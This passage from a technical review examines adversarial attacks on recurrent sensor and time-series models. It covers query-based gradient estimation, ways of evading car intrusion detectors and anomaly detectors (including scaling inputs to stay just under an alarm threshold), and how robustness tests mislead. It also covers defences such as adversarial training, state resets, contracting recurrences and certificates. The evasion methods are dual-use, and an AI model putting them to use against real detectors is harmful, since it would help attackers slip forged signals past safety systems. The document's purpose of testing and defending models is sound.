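Wang and colleagues tested their LSTMs on a public set of series that BIM had altered to fool a convolutional network. The average success rate was 19.54%, but most of that may be the LSTMs' ordinary errors. On six of the ten datasets, the public set had as many series as the test set, so we can compare the success rate with the LSTM's error rate on clean data. The success rate was only 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher on five of these datasets, and it was lower on the sixth. If Wang and colleagues counted every wrong label as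 a success, as their other results suggest, the perturbations had almost no effect on the LSTMs.

### Estimating gradients with queries

An attacker can also query the target and estimate its gradient from the scores it returns. Several existing methods change all the readings at once in a random direction $e$ and measure how the score $r$ changes. Ding and colleagues argue that this gives misleading estimates for strongly nonlinear models such as recurrent networks, and propose changing one reading at a time.

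Their example is the function $r = x_1 x_2$, whose gradient at $(2, 3)$ is $(3, 2)$. A small change in the direction $(1, -1)$ gives the poor estimate $(1, -1)$. The estimate is poor because it uses too few directions. The direction $(1, 1)$ gives $(5, 5)$, and the average of the two estimates is the correct gradient, $(3, 2)$. Nonlinearity isn't the cause, since the linear function $3x_1 + 2x_2$ gives exactly the same estimate for the direction $(1, -1)$.

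Their measurements are also evidence against the explanation. Estimates from joint changes identified the 50 most influential positions with 76.4% accuracy on a bidirectional recurrent network and 75.4% on a convolutional one. Yet SPSA, an attack that uses such estimates, succeeded on 14.8% of series for the recurrent network and 98.9% for the convolutional one.

Ding and colleagues save queries by using a tree to search for influential readings. They divide the series into four regions, change each region as a whole, keep up to 20 regions that most affect the score, and divide those again until only single time steps remain. They then estimate the gradient at these steps and alter the readings. They repeat the search until the label changes or they have altered 100 positions.

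For a 128-sample window, the search would test 4, 16, 64 and finally 40 regions, for a total of 124 queries. That is only four fewer than testing every time step individually. With three sensor axes, the gradient estimates add 60 queries, bringing each round to 184. Five rounds would take about 920 queries, or about 20 minutes on a live classifier that outputs one label every 1.28 seconds. The attacker would also have to submit the same window each time, which isn't possible through a sensor on a moving person.

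On the gesture data, the method produced the intended label for 24 of 88 test series (27.3%) with the LSTM, compared with 17 (19.3%) for the best earlier query attacks and 19 (21.6%) for PGD. PGD had the exact gradient, so its lower score suggests that it was poorly tuned.

### When the model or the sensor changes

Preparation ties most of these attacks to one version of the target.

| Attack | Needed beforehand | Needed for each series |
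|---|---|---|
| GENADA | Target's gradients, training series | One or more generator passes |
| TSFool | Labelled series with some errors, scores after each reading | Labels for points along a line |
| Transformation network | Target's predictions, trained student | Student's gradient, one generator pass |
| Universal perturbation | Ordinary attacks on sample series | One addition per reading |
| Transfer | Substitute model, similar data | Substitute's gradient |
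| Tree search (Ding and colleagues) | Nothing | Hundreds of scores from the target |

Suppose a manufacturer mounts the accelerometer upside down in a new version of the device and retrains the network to match. In the three-step network from the worked example, every reading changes sign, and so does the input weight. Lowering all the readings by 0.3 used to change the label from "moving" to "still". On the new device, the same perturbation raises the final state from 0.230 to 0.507, so the label stays "moving" by a wider margin. FGSM would immediately find the right direction from the new weights, but a universal perturbation or generator made for the old network would still change the readings in the wrong direction.

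TSFool's perturbations stop just beyond the boundary between two classes, so even minor retraining can shift the boundary enough to restore the correct label. The tree search works best after a model update because it queries the current model, but it is also the slowest once the attack begins.

Retraining a generator can be quick. Wang and colleagues' timings imply about 1.7 milliseconds per gradient for an LSTM and 128 readings, so the largest training run in the break-even table, which uses 245,000 gradients, would take about seven minutes. But the attacker would first have to notice the update and obtain the new weights. He would also need training data that match the new sensor or wearer, since Sah and Ghasemzadeh found that perturbations transfer poorly between systems with different data.

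## What robustness tests show, and when a failed attack misleads

Baronov and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a convolutional network called ResCNN and the transformer PatchTST. Besides their own generators, they ran FGSM and iterative FGSM (iFGSM) on all three, so their results bear on whether recurrent networks are easier or harder to fool than the alternatives. One result also shows how easily a robustness test can mislead.

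### Three networks on three datasets

The next table gives fooling rates, the share of test series whose predicted class changed under attack. iFGSM ran for ten iterations. The budget was between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data. Each generator figure is the best result from several generator architectures.

| Dataset | Target | FGSM | iFGSM | One-step generator | Iterative generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
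| PowerCons | LSTM | 0.361 | 0.113 | 0.185 | 0.674 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 0.382 | 0.674 | 0.661 | 0.572 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 0.382 | 0.887 | 0.456 | 0.744 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 0.533 | 0.820 | 0.713 | 0.773 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 0.876 | 0.969 | 0.773 | 0.907 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 0.064 | 0.989 | 0.873 | 0.773 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 0.824 | 0.873 | 0.789 | 0.757 |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 0.629 | 0.893 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
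| Strawberry | ResCNN | 0.227 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.530 |

Which network looks most robust depends on the attack, so testing with FGSM alone can be misleading. ResCNN has the lowest average fooling rate under FGSM, 0.22, compared with 0.57 for the LSTM and 0.63 for PatchTST. But it has the highest under iFGSM, 0.95, compared with 0.60 for the LSTM and 0.85 for PatchTST.

A fairer comparison uses the strongest attack on each network. By this measure, the LSTM has the lowest fooling rate on GunPoint and Strawberry and ties with PatchTST on PowerCons. But part of this advantage may come from the LSTM's errors on clean data. An attack that pushes predictions away from the true label leaves wrong predictions as they are, so its fooling rate can't go much above the network's accuracy on clean data. An LSTM that classified 85% of series correctly would have a fooling rate of at most about 0.85, however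 easy it was to fool. The table doesn't include accuracy on clean data, so we can't correct for this.

### When ten steps do worse than one

In eight of the nine cases, iFGSM changed the target's predictions more often than FGSM did. The exception is the LSTM on PowerCons, where FGSM changed about 65 of the 180 predictions and iFGSM only about 20. The iterative generator changed about 121 of them.

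If the budgets were equal, iFGSM could have produced every FGSM perturbation, because ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ add up to FGSM's single step if no gradient changes sign along the way. The generator's result also shows that most of these series have a harmful perturbation within the budget. At most a third of the predictions are stable, although 89% would seem stable from iFGSM alone.

The LSTM's gradients may have been uninformative, which is gradient masking, or the attack may have used them badly. The two can overlap. Suppose that changing one reading by 0.05 raises the loss a little, changing it by 0.15 lowers the loss, and changing it by the full budget of 0.3 flips the label. FGSM changes the reading by 0.3 in one step. iFGSM, with steps of 0.03, increases the change to 0.03 and then 0.06, where the loss has started to fall, so it steps back. After ten iterations the change is still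 only 0.06. The gradient was correct at every point but didn't show that the loss rises again at larger changes.

Small steps also leave part of the budget unused, because steps in opposite directions cancel, whereas FGSM always uses the full $\varepsilon$. Baronov and colleagues give the step size only as a range, from $\varepsilon/10$ to $\varepsilon$, so it is unclear whether this explains the low score.

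### Saturated gates and gradients of zero

The gates in a recurrent network can make its gradients uninformative. A gate with value $z$ has slope $z(1-z)$ with respect to its total input, so at $z = 0.999$ a small change in that input changes the gate by only a thousandth as much. Judging by the gradient, an attacker can hardly affect the gate. Yet if the total input fell by 7, the gate would drop to about 0.5 and the cell would discard half of its old state.

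A gate near 0 blocks the gradient from flowing back through time. If a gate stays at 0.001 for 16 steps, the direct path multiplies the gradient by $10^{-48}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. As with the saturated tanh unit, this is gradient masking only if a larger perturbation within the budget would change the label.

FGSM and iFGSM use only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of $10^{-40}$ moves a reading as far as a gradient of 1, but a gradient of exactly zero doesn't move it. Suppose the gates saturate after three iterations of iFGSM with steps of $\varepsilon/10$, and the gradients for some readings become zero. Those readings stop after moving at most $0.3\varepsilon$, whereas FGSM moves them by the full $\varepsilon$ because it uses the gradient at the clean series. This could produce the pattern on PowerCons, but the published results don't show whether it did.

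The loss function can also make the gradient zero. If a two-class network has a single output score, the gradient of its loss is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the true label, 0 or 1. At a score of 20 for a series whose label is 1, this difference is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1. The gradient for every reading is then zero, even if the recurrent layers would have passed a nonzero gradient back intact.

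### Telling the causes apart

Baronov and colleagues trained the successful generator by backpropagating through the same LSTM, so the LSTM's gradients can't have been useless everywhere. FGSM's 0.361 supports this. But training combines gradients from many series and from many partly altered versions of each, so a generator can learn a pattern from series with informative gradients and apply it to series without them. Its success therefore doesn't rule out a poor step size, dips in the loss, or saturation on some series.

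Someone with the trained LSTM could narrow this down by recording the loss and the gradients after each iteration.

| What the record shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Loss still rising at the last iteration | Too few iterations, or steps too small |
| Loss jumping up and down | Steps too large, or dropout left on |
| Loss flat, many gradients exactly zero | Saturation or rounding |
| Loss flat, gradients not zero, other starting points do better | A local peak in the loss |

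If a carefully tuned gradient attack still fails where a gradient-free attack succeeds, gradient masking is the better explanation. Ding and colleagues' query attack did better than PGD on an LSTM, which could be a mild case of masking unless PGD was poorly tuned.

### Intrusion detectors in cars

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) compared six detectors that look for forged messages on a car's internal network. Four read 39 messages, predict the next one and raise an alarm if the prediction is too far off. These four are a short LSTM with two layers, a long LSTM with four, and two GRUs with similar layouts. The fifth, CANdito, also contains LSTM layers but compresses and reconstructs a whole window of 40 messages. The sixth is a feed-forward network that checks one message at a time.

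The attacker starts with forged messages and alters them for up to 50 iterations, stopping once the detector's score falls below the alarm threshold. Longari and colleagues used two versions of BIM and one of DeepFool. They tested them on five kinds of synthetic forgery in real traffic from one car, and on recordings of real attacks that forged the engine speed and the gear position in another car.

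The table shows how many percentage points of detection rate each detector lost to white-box attacks, averaged over the three algorithms. The last column, calculated from the published figures, excludes two kinds of forgery that replay old messages. The feed-forward network detected almost none of these even without perturbations, so the attacks could hardly lower its detection rate.

| Detector | All forgeries | Without replays |
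|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 20.6 | 28.9 |
| Short LSTM | 24.0 | 22.3 |
| Long LSTM | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Short GRU | 21.3 | 19.7 |
| Long GRU | 23.2 | 21.8 |
| CANdito | 4.6 | 2.7 |

The short and long LSTMs lost almost the same amount. Without the replays, the four recurrent predictors did somewhat better than the feed-forward network, but the largest difference was between those predictors and CANdito, which is also recurrent. If these figures measured robustness, they would suggest that what a detector predicts or reconstructs matters more than whether it is recurrent.

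On the recorded attacks, both versions of BIM left all six detection rates at 100%, and only DeepFool evaded the detectors. A tester who had run only BIM would have wrongly reported perfect robustness.

DeepFool's white-box search on the LSTMs also missed harmful perturbations. Using the short LSTM's own gradients, it lowered that model's detection rate by 32 points for forged engine speeds and 40 for forged gear positions. For the long LSTM, the drops were 25 and 54 points. But messages that DeepFool had computed for the feed-forward network lowered the rates of both LSTMs by about 85 and 83 points, without larger changes. Their average change rounds to 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the changes computed for the LSTMs averaged up to 0.20.

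Rounding may be part of the reason. After every iteration, the attack rounds each signal to a value the message can carry. In an 8-bit signal, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, so a signal moved by less than 0.002 rounds back to its previous value, and the next iteration may repeat the same step.

The same caution applies to CANdito's low losses. Most of the white-box attacks on it changed the messages by an average of 0.02 or less, which suggests that the search barely progressed. For forged gear positions, the results list an 86-point drop from messages computed for the feed-forward network and no drop from the white-box attack. The paper's text contradicts the 86-point drop by describing CANdito as the only detector that no model's messages evaded, so one of the two must be wrong.

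A fall in the detection rate can also overstate what the attacker gained. In one kind of forgery, the attacker gradually moves a signal to a false value. Longari and colleagues found several cases where the perturbation pushed the signal almost back to normal, so the messages evaded the detector because hardly any forgery remained.

They also tested whether an attacker could compute the messages in advance, since the search is too slow for the car's network. They took sequences that had completely evaded a recurrent predictor and looked for other moments when the same sequences would work. They found many such moments for two of the twelve message types, whose signals change slowly. For the other ten, the sequences worked only after an almost identical run of messages, with more than 37 matching on average, so a perturbation computed for one context was of little use in another.

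### Forecasts of household power

An older comparison seems to favour recurrent networks. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU to forecast a household's electricity use from 14 hourly readings of each of seven quantities. The FGSM and BIM attacks both had a perturbation budget of 0.2, and BIM took 200 steps of 0.001.

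| Network | Error without attack | Increase under FGSM | Increase under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.562 | 19.9% | 25.9% |
| LSTM | 0.541 | 12.3% | 22.9% |
| GRU | 0.543 | 11.0% | 21.7% |

The errors are root mean squared errors in kilowatts. Mode and Hoque conclude that the convolutional network is more sensitive to attack, but its disadvantage relative to the LSTM shrinks from 7.6 percentage points to 3.0 under BIM, the stronger attack. BIM took 200 steps of 0.001, which add up to exactly the budget of 0.2, so a reading could reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changed sign. A better search might have narrowed the gap further or reversed it.

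The size of the networks is also unclear. The LSTM and the GRU have 100 units in each of three layers according to the text, but 30 according to the list of settings. The convolutional network has 60 units per layer, so the comparison could favour either side.

Even when the average increase is about a quarter, individual errors can be much larger. At one hour, the convolutional network forecast 2.10 kilowatts without an attack, 1.36 under FGSM and 0.37 under BIM.

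### An LSTM with a single time step

Some comparisons include an LSTM but hardly test recurrence. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) classify network traffic records, each described by 30 numbers such as packet counts and durations. They feed all 30 to the LSTM at once, as a sequence of length one.

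With a zero starting state, as is usual, the update of the memory cell becomes

$$c_1 = f_1 \odot c_0 + i_1 \odot \tilde c_1 = i_1 \odot \tilde c_1.$$

The forget gate $f_1$ multiplies a cell state of zeros, and the recurrent weights multiply a hidden state of zeros, so neither can affect the result. This leaves a feed-forward network with some gates, in which a perturbation at one time step cannot affect another.

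The other neural network in the comparison is called a CNN, but its description lists six fully connected layers and no convolutional ones. The table shows both networks' accuracy under FGSM and under PGD with 40 iterations. The attack budget is measured in standard deviations of each input feature.

| Budget | LSTM, FGSM | "CNN", FGSM | LSTM, PGD | "CNN", PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.0% | 95.5% | 68.6% | 85.4% |
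| 0.05 | 58.3% | 56.1% | 49.0% | 45.3% |
| 0.1 | 51.3% | 49.5% | 29.6% | 28.7% |

Without an attack, the LSTM and the "CNN" are both about 99% accurate. The LSTM does slightly better than the "CNN" at the two larger budgets but much worse at the smallest, even though Raj and colleagues had suggested that its gates might filter out small perturbations as noise. They recommend the "CNN" for practical use. That advice may hold for these records, but it does not carry over to an LSTM that reads a sensor signal over time.

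They also report a robustness score that they call CLEVER. CLEVER normally estimates the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer, but their formula averages the distances between samples of the same class. The formula does not use the classifier, so every model would get the same score on the same samples.

### Checking a robustness claim

None of these tests shows whether recurrence makes a sensor model more or less robust. The LSTM's advantages in the tests by Baronov and colleagues and by Mode and Hoque may only mean that gradient attacks worked less well on it. Readers should check the attack before treating a low success rate as evidence of robustness.

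A robustness test can mislead if it leaves out the system's real preprocessing. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* tested a convolutional network, not a recurrent one, but its lesson applies to both. The system rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fills short windows with zeros at the front. An attack on the rescaled window can produce a mean other than 0 or alter the padding, which no real signal could do. Such an attack, run with a standard library, seemed to leave only 9.5% of windows unharmed. When the researchers checked its perturbations on the deployed system, 76.7% of windows were unharmed.

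Ignoring the preprocessing can also make a model look too robust. When PGD accounted for all of the preprocessing, 83.8% of windows survived. When PGD could alter the padding, 71.6% seemed to survive, but the true figure was 91.9% because many of the attacks relied on changes to the padding that the deployed system undid.

The tester next checks the gradient itself by comparing a few gradients with finite differences, counting exact zeros at each time step, and repeating the attack in double precision. The saturated unit's derivative of about $10^{-76}$ over 50 steps would not round to zero in double precision, which can represent numbers down to about $10^{-308}$. FGSM would then move the early reading by the full budget, which might be enough to switch the unit. If the unit stayed saturated for much more than 200 steps, the derivative would round to zero even in double precision.

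Raising the budget tests whether the attack as a whole works. With no limit, an attacker could replace any window with one from another class, so accuracy must eventually fall past the level of random guessing to zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack is failing. For the collimator network, accuracy fell from 93.9% without an attack to 87.2%, 79.4% and 39.2% at three budgets, each double the last. Accuracy showed no sign of levelling off, but the test ended well before it reached zero.

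The tester should also increase the number of iterations until the loss stops rising, and try several step sizes and starting points. If the iterative attack includes FGSM's perturbation among its starting points and keeps the best perturbation from any iteration, it can't do worse than FGSM. On PowerCons, this alone would have raised iFGSM's result from 0.113 to at least 0.361. For a network with stable resting states, some starting points should move a whole stretch of early readings to the edge of the perturbation budget, because small random changes may not be enough to leave a resting state. The choice of software also affects the result. On the collimator network, PGD with the same settings left 79.4% of windows unharmed in one library and 83.8% in another, so the true figure is at most 79.4%.

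On windows where the first attack fails, the tester can try a gradient-free attack and perturbations computed for other models. If either works, the first attack failed because of gradient masking or a poor search, as happened when messages computed for the feed-forward network fooled the LSTM detectors. If neither works, the result is less conclusive, because gradient-free attacks can also be badly tuned.

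Finally, a recurrent model needs to be tested the way it will be used. In all the tests above, the LSTMs and GRUs processed separate windows, series or records. For stateful deployment, the tester could run the network on a clean stream until it reaches a typical state, attack a few seconds of input, and then continue with clean readings until the labels match those of a copy that was not attacked. Repeating the test with random noise of equal size would show how much of the disturbance is due to the attack. The length of each run of wrong labels matters as well as the total, since a user may overlook one wrong label but not a minute of them.

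### The checks that slow gradients discourage

Wang and colleagues' timings imply 1.7 milliseconds per gradient, so ten-step iFGSM on 1,000 windows takes 17 seconds. A test with 1,000 iterations, three step sizes, ten starting points and six budgets needs 180,000 gradients per window, which takes about five minutes for one window and three and a half days for 1,000.

Only the iterations have to run one after another, so testers have the most reason to limit those. Baronov and colleagues used ten, Raj and colleagues 40, and Longari and colleagues up to 50. All three groups, and Mode and Hoque, started every search at the original input instead of trying random starting points.

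Long stateful runs are the next most tempting check to skip. An hour of signal at 50 Hz contains 180,000 readings. One gradient through all of them would take about 2.4 seconds, so 100 iterations on a single stream would take about four minutes. Testers may also skip gradient-free attacks because they are slow. HopSkipJump averages 12.3 seconds per series, so 1,000 windows would take nearly three and a half hours.

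Slow gradients don't justify leaving out the real preprocessing, which adds little computation, or skipping double precision, which a tester can try on a few dozen windows. The large search is also manageable on a sample of 100 randomly chosen windows, where it takes eight and a half hours. It takes less if the tester drops each window once an attack succeeds, since a perturbation that works within one budget also falls within every larger budget.

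## Defences for recurrent sensor models and what they cost

Gradients that are slow to compute protect a recurrent sensor model only when the attacker must respond to live readings and uses an attack as slow as PGD. They do not protect against perturbations or generators prepared in advance, or against attacks on stored recordings. They also offer little protection against a fast method such as Deka and colleagues' feedback rule.

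The same slowness affects the defender, who can't avoid it by preparing early. An attacker may need only one perturbation that works, but a defender who wants a robust model has to attack it throughout training and again in testing. A slower network would delay a live attacker, but it would also make each of the defender's own attacks take longer to compute.

Frequent retraining might spoil perturbations made for an older version of the model. In *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM for cars in 48 to 94 seconds on a computing cluster. They point out that this is fast enough to update the model every two minutes, but they did not test whether old perturbations stop working after an update. A network retrained on the same data may well make similar mistakes.

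### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the model to give the right answer on attacked inputs. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The attack handles the inner maximization, and ordinary training handles the outer minimization. For each batch, the program runs PGD for $K$ steps against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered windows. The attack takes $K$ forward and backward passes and the update takes one more, so training takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as usual, or about eleven times as much with ten attack steps.

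Wang and colleagues' timings imply that each gradient takes 1.7 milliseconds to compute. At that speed, 50 epochs of ordinary training on 10,000 windows of 128 readings would take about 14 minutes. Ten-step adversarial training would take 2.6 hours, and 100-step adversarial training almost a day. The finished model would run as fast as one trained the ordinary way.

A defender can avoid most of this computation by computing the perturbations once, before training. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, did this for an LSTM that forecasts household power use. At the largest perturbation budget, BIM raised the undefended model's error from 0.076 to 0.458. After training on BIM examples, the model's error was 0.107 under attack and 0.080 on clean data. But these perturbations target the old weights, and the model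 may develop new weaknesses as it trains.

Their results on a second LSTM, which predicts when hard disks will fail, look too good. After the model was trained on BIM examples, its error was 0.013 at all five attack budgets, although the largest budget was almost four times the smallest. A working attack should do more damage with a larger budget. The constant error could mean that the gradients had become uninformative, or that they tested the model with perturbations made for the undefended one. The error on clean data also fell from 0.072 to 0.013, so better resistance to attacks does not explain much of the improvement.

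Krishan and colleagues always used BIM steps of 0.01, so an attack at the largest hard-disk budget took 1,104 iterations per series. Repeating that attack at every weight update would have made training take about 1,100 times as much computation. They also tried disturbing the gradients inside the network during training, which takes much less computation. At the smallest FGSM budget on the hard-disk data, one version of this method raised the error under attack from 0.124 to 0.142. All their tests used FGSM or BIM, the two attacks they had trained against.

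### An LSTM for in-vehicle messages

Dang and colleagues tested their models on attacks that were not in the training data. Their LSTM has 128 units and takes 20 signals from a Kia Soul's internal network, such as engine speed and steering angle. It detects whether a ten-second window contains false data. The researchers created the false data by replacing one second of 11 signals with random values within each signal's normal range. The attacker then perturbs a window containing false data so that the LSTM labels it normal.

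The training program repeatedly attacks 200 windows and retrains the model for 30 epochs on equal numbers of clean and attacked windows. In the "challenging" versions, it keeps an attacked window only if the model's confidence in the correct label is below 0.5, meaning the attack succeeded. This takes much less computation than the full min-max objective. One round of retraining uses about 12,000 gradients, and attacking 200 windows with 20-step BIM adds 4,000, a third more.

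The table gives the percentage of correct labels after each kind of training.

| Training data | No attack | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | DeepFool variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked windows | 100 | 37 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| All FGSM | 97.9 | 99.5 | 96.3 | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| Challenging FGSM | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| All BIM | 99.5 | 97.9 | 99.5 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Challenging BIM | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 93.2 | 94.2 |

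None of these models was trained on DeepFool examples, so the 98.9% is better evidence of robustness than a score against the training attack. Testing only against the training attack can mislead, since the model trained on all BIM examples scored 99.5% against BIM but 25.3% against DeepFool.

Stronger attacks could still lower the best scores. Dang and colleagues ran BIM for 20 steps from the original window and report no random restarts. In this test, they limited the $L_2$ norm of the FGSM and BIM perturbations. The same numerical limit on the $L_\infty$ norm allows far larger changes in total, and under it both attacks fooled the undefended model 99% of the time. They report no results for the defended models under that limit.

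The defence also adds FGSM or BIM noise to each input at test time to disrupt any perturbation already in it. DeepFool stops just beyond the decision boundary, so a little extra noise could push the window back to the correct side. An attacker who knew about this step would include it in the optimisation and move further past the boundary. The tests do not include such an attack.

The DeepFool variant may also fail because it computes each step from the loss and its gradient. If adversarial training makes the LSTM so confident that its output rounds to exactly 1, both are zero and the attack can't take a step.

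The test set is also small. The published percentages fit a set of 190 windows, so 99.5% means one error. Each window lasts ten seconds and starts one second after the previous one, so successive windows share nine seconds of data. If the researchers split the windows at random, many test windows were nearly identical to training windows.

### Adversarial training outside LSTMs

Anand and Pappas used adversarial training on their state-space forecaster. Its state update is linear, so it serves as a comparison case rather than as evidence about LSTMs. They first trained it normally, then fine-tuned it on attacked inputs with the correct future values as targets. Each attack stopped when a detector's score reached the alarm threshold. The table gives mean absolute errors on three public datasets before and after fine-tuning.

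| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

The error under attack fell by 3% to 16%, but not always because the model resisted the attack better. On river flow, the attack added 1.44 to the error before fine-tuning and 2.75 afterwards, so the attacked forecasts improved only because the clean forecasts improved more. Anand and Pappas attribute a similar gain in clean accuracy on electricity data to reduced overfitting.

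Adversarial training may not help with ordinary sensor faults either. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) applied PGD training to five kinds of forecaster, including a GRU, and tested them on eight simulated faults. Averaged across the models, PGD training reduced the relative damage from the worst fault on air-quality and wind-turbine data, where noise and other wrong values did the most harm. It increased the relative damage on road-traffic data, where missing or frozen readings did more harm. The faults were not adversarial, so the results are little evidence about robustness to attacks.

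### Resetting the state

Resetting the hidden state before each window removes the effects of earlier perturbations from it. An attack like the one Liu and colleagues ran on network traffic, which changed the labels of later, untouched records, therefore can't affect records after the reset.

The defender loses all information from before the reset. Labels are also unreliable just after a reset. In more than half of Kızılateş's test windows, the label had not yet settled at sample 64. One solution is to run two copies of the network, reset each one every 128 readings, and stagger the resets by 64 readings. The program takes the label from the copy that has gone longer since its last reset, so each label is based on at least 64 readings.

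The second copy doubles the computation. On the faster of Kızılateş's two chips, two updates take 18.4 milliseconds, just under the 20 milliseconds between readings. On the slower chip they take 26 milliseconds, so the program would fall behind.

Resets don't protect against an attacker who keeps altering readings, because he can attack each new window separately. If he knows when the resets happen, he can also place a single perturbation right after a reset, so that it affects the model for as long as possible before the next one.

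### Contracting recurrences

The defender can instead train a network in which every disturbance shrinks. The recurrence is contracting if the largest singular value of the state matrix $A_t$ is at most some $\rho < 1$ for every possible state and reading. Let $b$ be the largest singular value that the input matrix $B_t$ can have, and let the attacker change each reading by at most $\alpha$. Then

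$$\|e_t\| \le \rho\,\|e_{t-1}\| + b\,\alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|e_t\| \le \frac{b\,\alpha}{1-\rho}.$$

This bound holds for attacks of any length and for large changes, because $\rho$ and $b$ apply everywhere. It makes the network Lipschitz-bounded, meaning the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input.

The slope of tanh is at most 1, so in a plain tanh network it is enough to keep the largest singular value of the recurrent weight matrix $U$ at or below $\rho$. The training program can check this value after each update and scale $U$ down if it exceeds $\rho$. This takes little time for a 16 × 16 matrix, and the trained network runs at its usual speed.

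The defence limits the network's memory, because the network forgets real information at least as fast as $\rho$ requires. The table shows this for a sensor at 50 Hz.

| $\rho$ | Most that can remain after one second | Limit on the error under constant attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 10 times the largest one-step effect |
| 0.98 | 36% | 50 times |
| 0.99 | 61% | 100 times |

A contracting network also can't have two stable resting states. The tanh unit with a weight of 3 could store one early event indefinitely, but an attacker could switch it to its other resting state. Contraction removes this weakness, but it also prevents the network from storing useful facts this way, such as that the wearer put the device on upside down.

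The three-step network from the worked example, with a recurrent weight of 0.8 and an input weight of 0.5, is already contracting, so its error can never exceed $0.5\alpha/(1-0.8) = 2.5\alpha$, however long the stream. The final state was 0.230 and the label changes at 0, so the label is guaranteed for any $\alpha$ below 0.092. If we count only the three steps that the attacker can alter, the error is at most $0.5(1+0.8+0.64)\alpha = 1.22\alpha$, and the guaranteed budget rises to 0.189. The true limit is about 0.203, so the three-step bound is quite tight, but the bound for an endless stream guarantees less than half of the true limit.

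Contraction is harder to ensure in a gated cell, where a disturbance also changes the gates. In Kızılateş's cell, a gate at 0.5 multiplies a state of up to about 62. The derivative through the gate can then reach roughly 62 × 0.25, or 15.5, times the recurrent weight. A designer would therefore have to limit the state as well as the weights.

Checking singular values can also reject networks that are safe in the long run. The matrix with 0.9 on its diagonal and 5 in the corner has a singular value above 5, although every disturbance eventually dies out. Measuring the second component in units a hundred times smaller turns the 5 into 0.05 and lowers the largest singular value to 0.925. The matrix is contracting in these units, but the guarantee still has to allow for the temporary 19-fold growth in the original units. For a nonlinear network, the same units have to work at every state.

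Forecasters that feed their own predictions back as inputs need a stable feedback loop too. Anand and Pappas show that if this loop has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in magnitude, their error bound grows exponentially with the forecasting horizon. In their sine-wave tests, the error rose with the horizon even though the largest eigenvalue was between 0.998 and 1.003. They did not train a model with the largest eigenvalue held well below 1, so it is unknown how much accuracy this would lose.

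### Detecting altered signals

A detector checks for signs of tampering without changing the model. It can compare each reading with a prediction, compare several sensors with one another, or use a network trained on attacked and clean windows. It can also use an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs each window, because unusual windows tend to have a larger reconstruction error.

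Every detector needs a threshold, and a strict one causes false alarms. The accelerometer system produces 67,500 windows a day if it starts a new one every 64 samples. A detector that wrongly flags one clean window in a thousand would raise about 68 false alarms a day. The system also has to handle the data it flags. Dang and colleagues divert suspicious messages to storage, which takes 0.8 milliseconds. If the system discards flagged data instead, an attacker can set off the detector to make it throw away real readings.

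A looser detection threshold lets an attacker make larger perturbations without being caught. On electricity data, Anand and Pappas compared an autoencoder with a simpler detector that measures the forecasting error, each paired with a forecaster fine-tuned against it. The simpler detector did better on total error and false alarms. The autoencoder let through perturbations almost three times as large, and the total error was 225, compared with 108 for the simpler detector. It also raised four or five false alarms a month, while the simpler detector raised two or three a year. Anand and Pappas prefer the autoencoder because the attack caused less error per unit of perturbation, 0.35 against 0.46.

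An attacker can sometimes stay below the threshold without using gradients. Suppose the true future values have a norm of 1,000 and the detector raises an alarm when the forecast differs from them by more than 400. If the forecaster is accurate and roughly linear, multiplying all its inputs by 1.39 scales the forecast by about the same factor and produces an error of about 390, just under the threshold.

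Anand and Pappas tried this attack on the three public datasets. It produced an average error of 922 on US births, compared with 380 for PGD, and 0.261 on San Francisco traffic, compared with 0.069 for PGD. Their PGD attack stops at the first step that would trigger the alarm, which may leave it far from the best perturbation. Slow differentiation does not affect the simple attack, but calculating the factor requires the true future values, which an attacker would have to estimate on a live stream.

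Sokerin et al. and Zizzo et al. also evaded detectors by designing their attacks to account for them. Detection still has some value against such an attacker, because evading the detector made the attack somewhat less harmful in Sokerin et al.'s tests and required extra gradients, which would make a live deadline harder to meet.

### Bounds across an LSTM gate

Adversarial training and detection can fail against an attack that nobody tried. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the output. One way to obtain a certificate is bound propagation, which calculates a range that must contain each quantity in the network under any such perturbation.

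An LSTM is difficult to bound because its gates multiply quantities that both depend on the attacker. Writing $v_f$, $v_i$, $v_g$ and $v_o$ for the weighted sums that enter the forget gate, input gate, candidate and output gate, the update is

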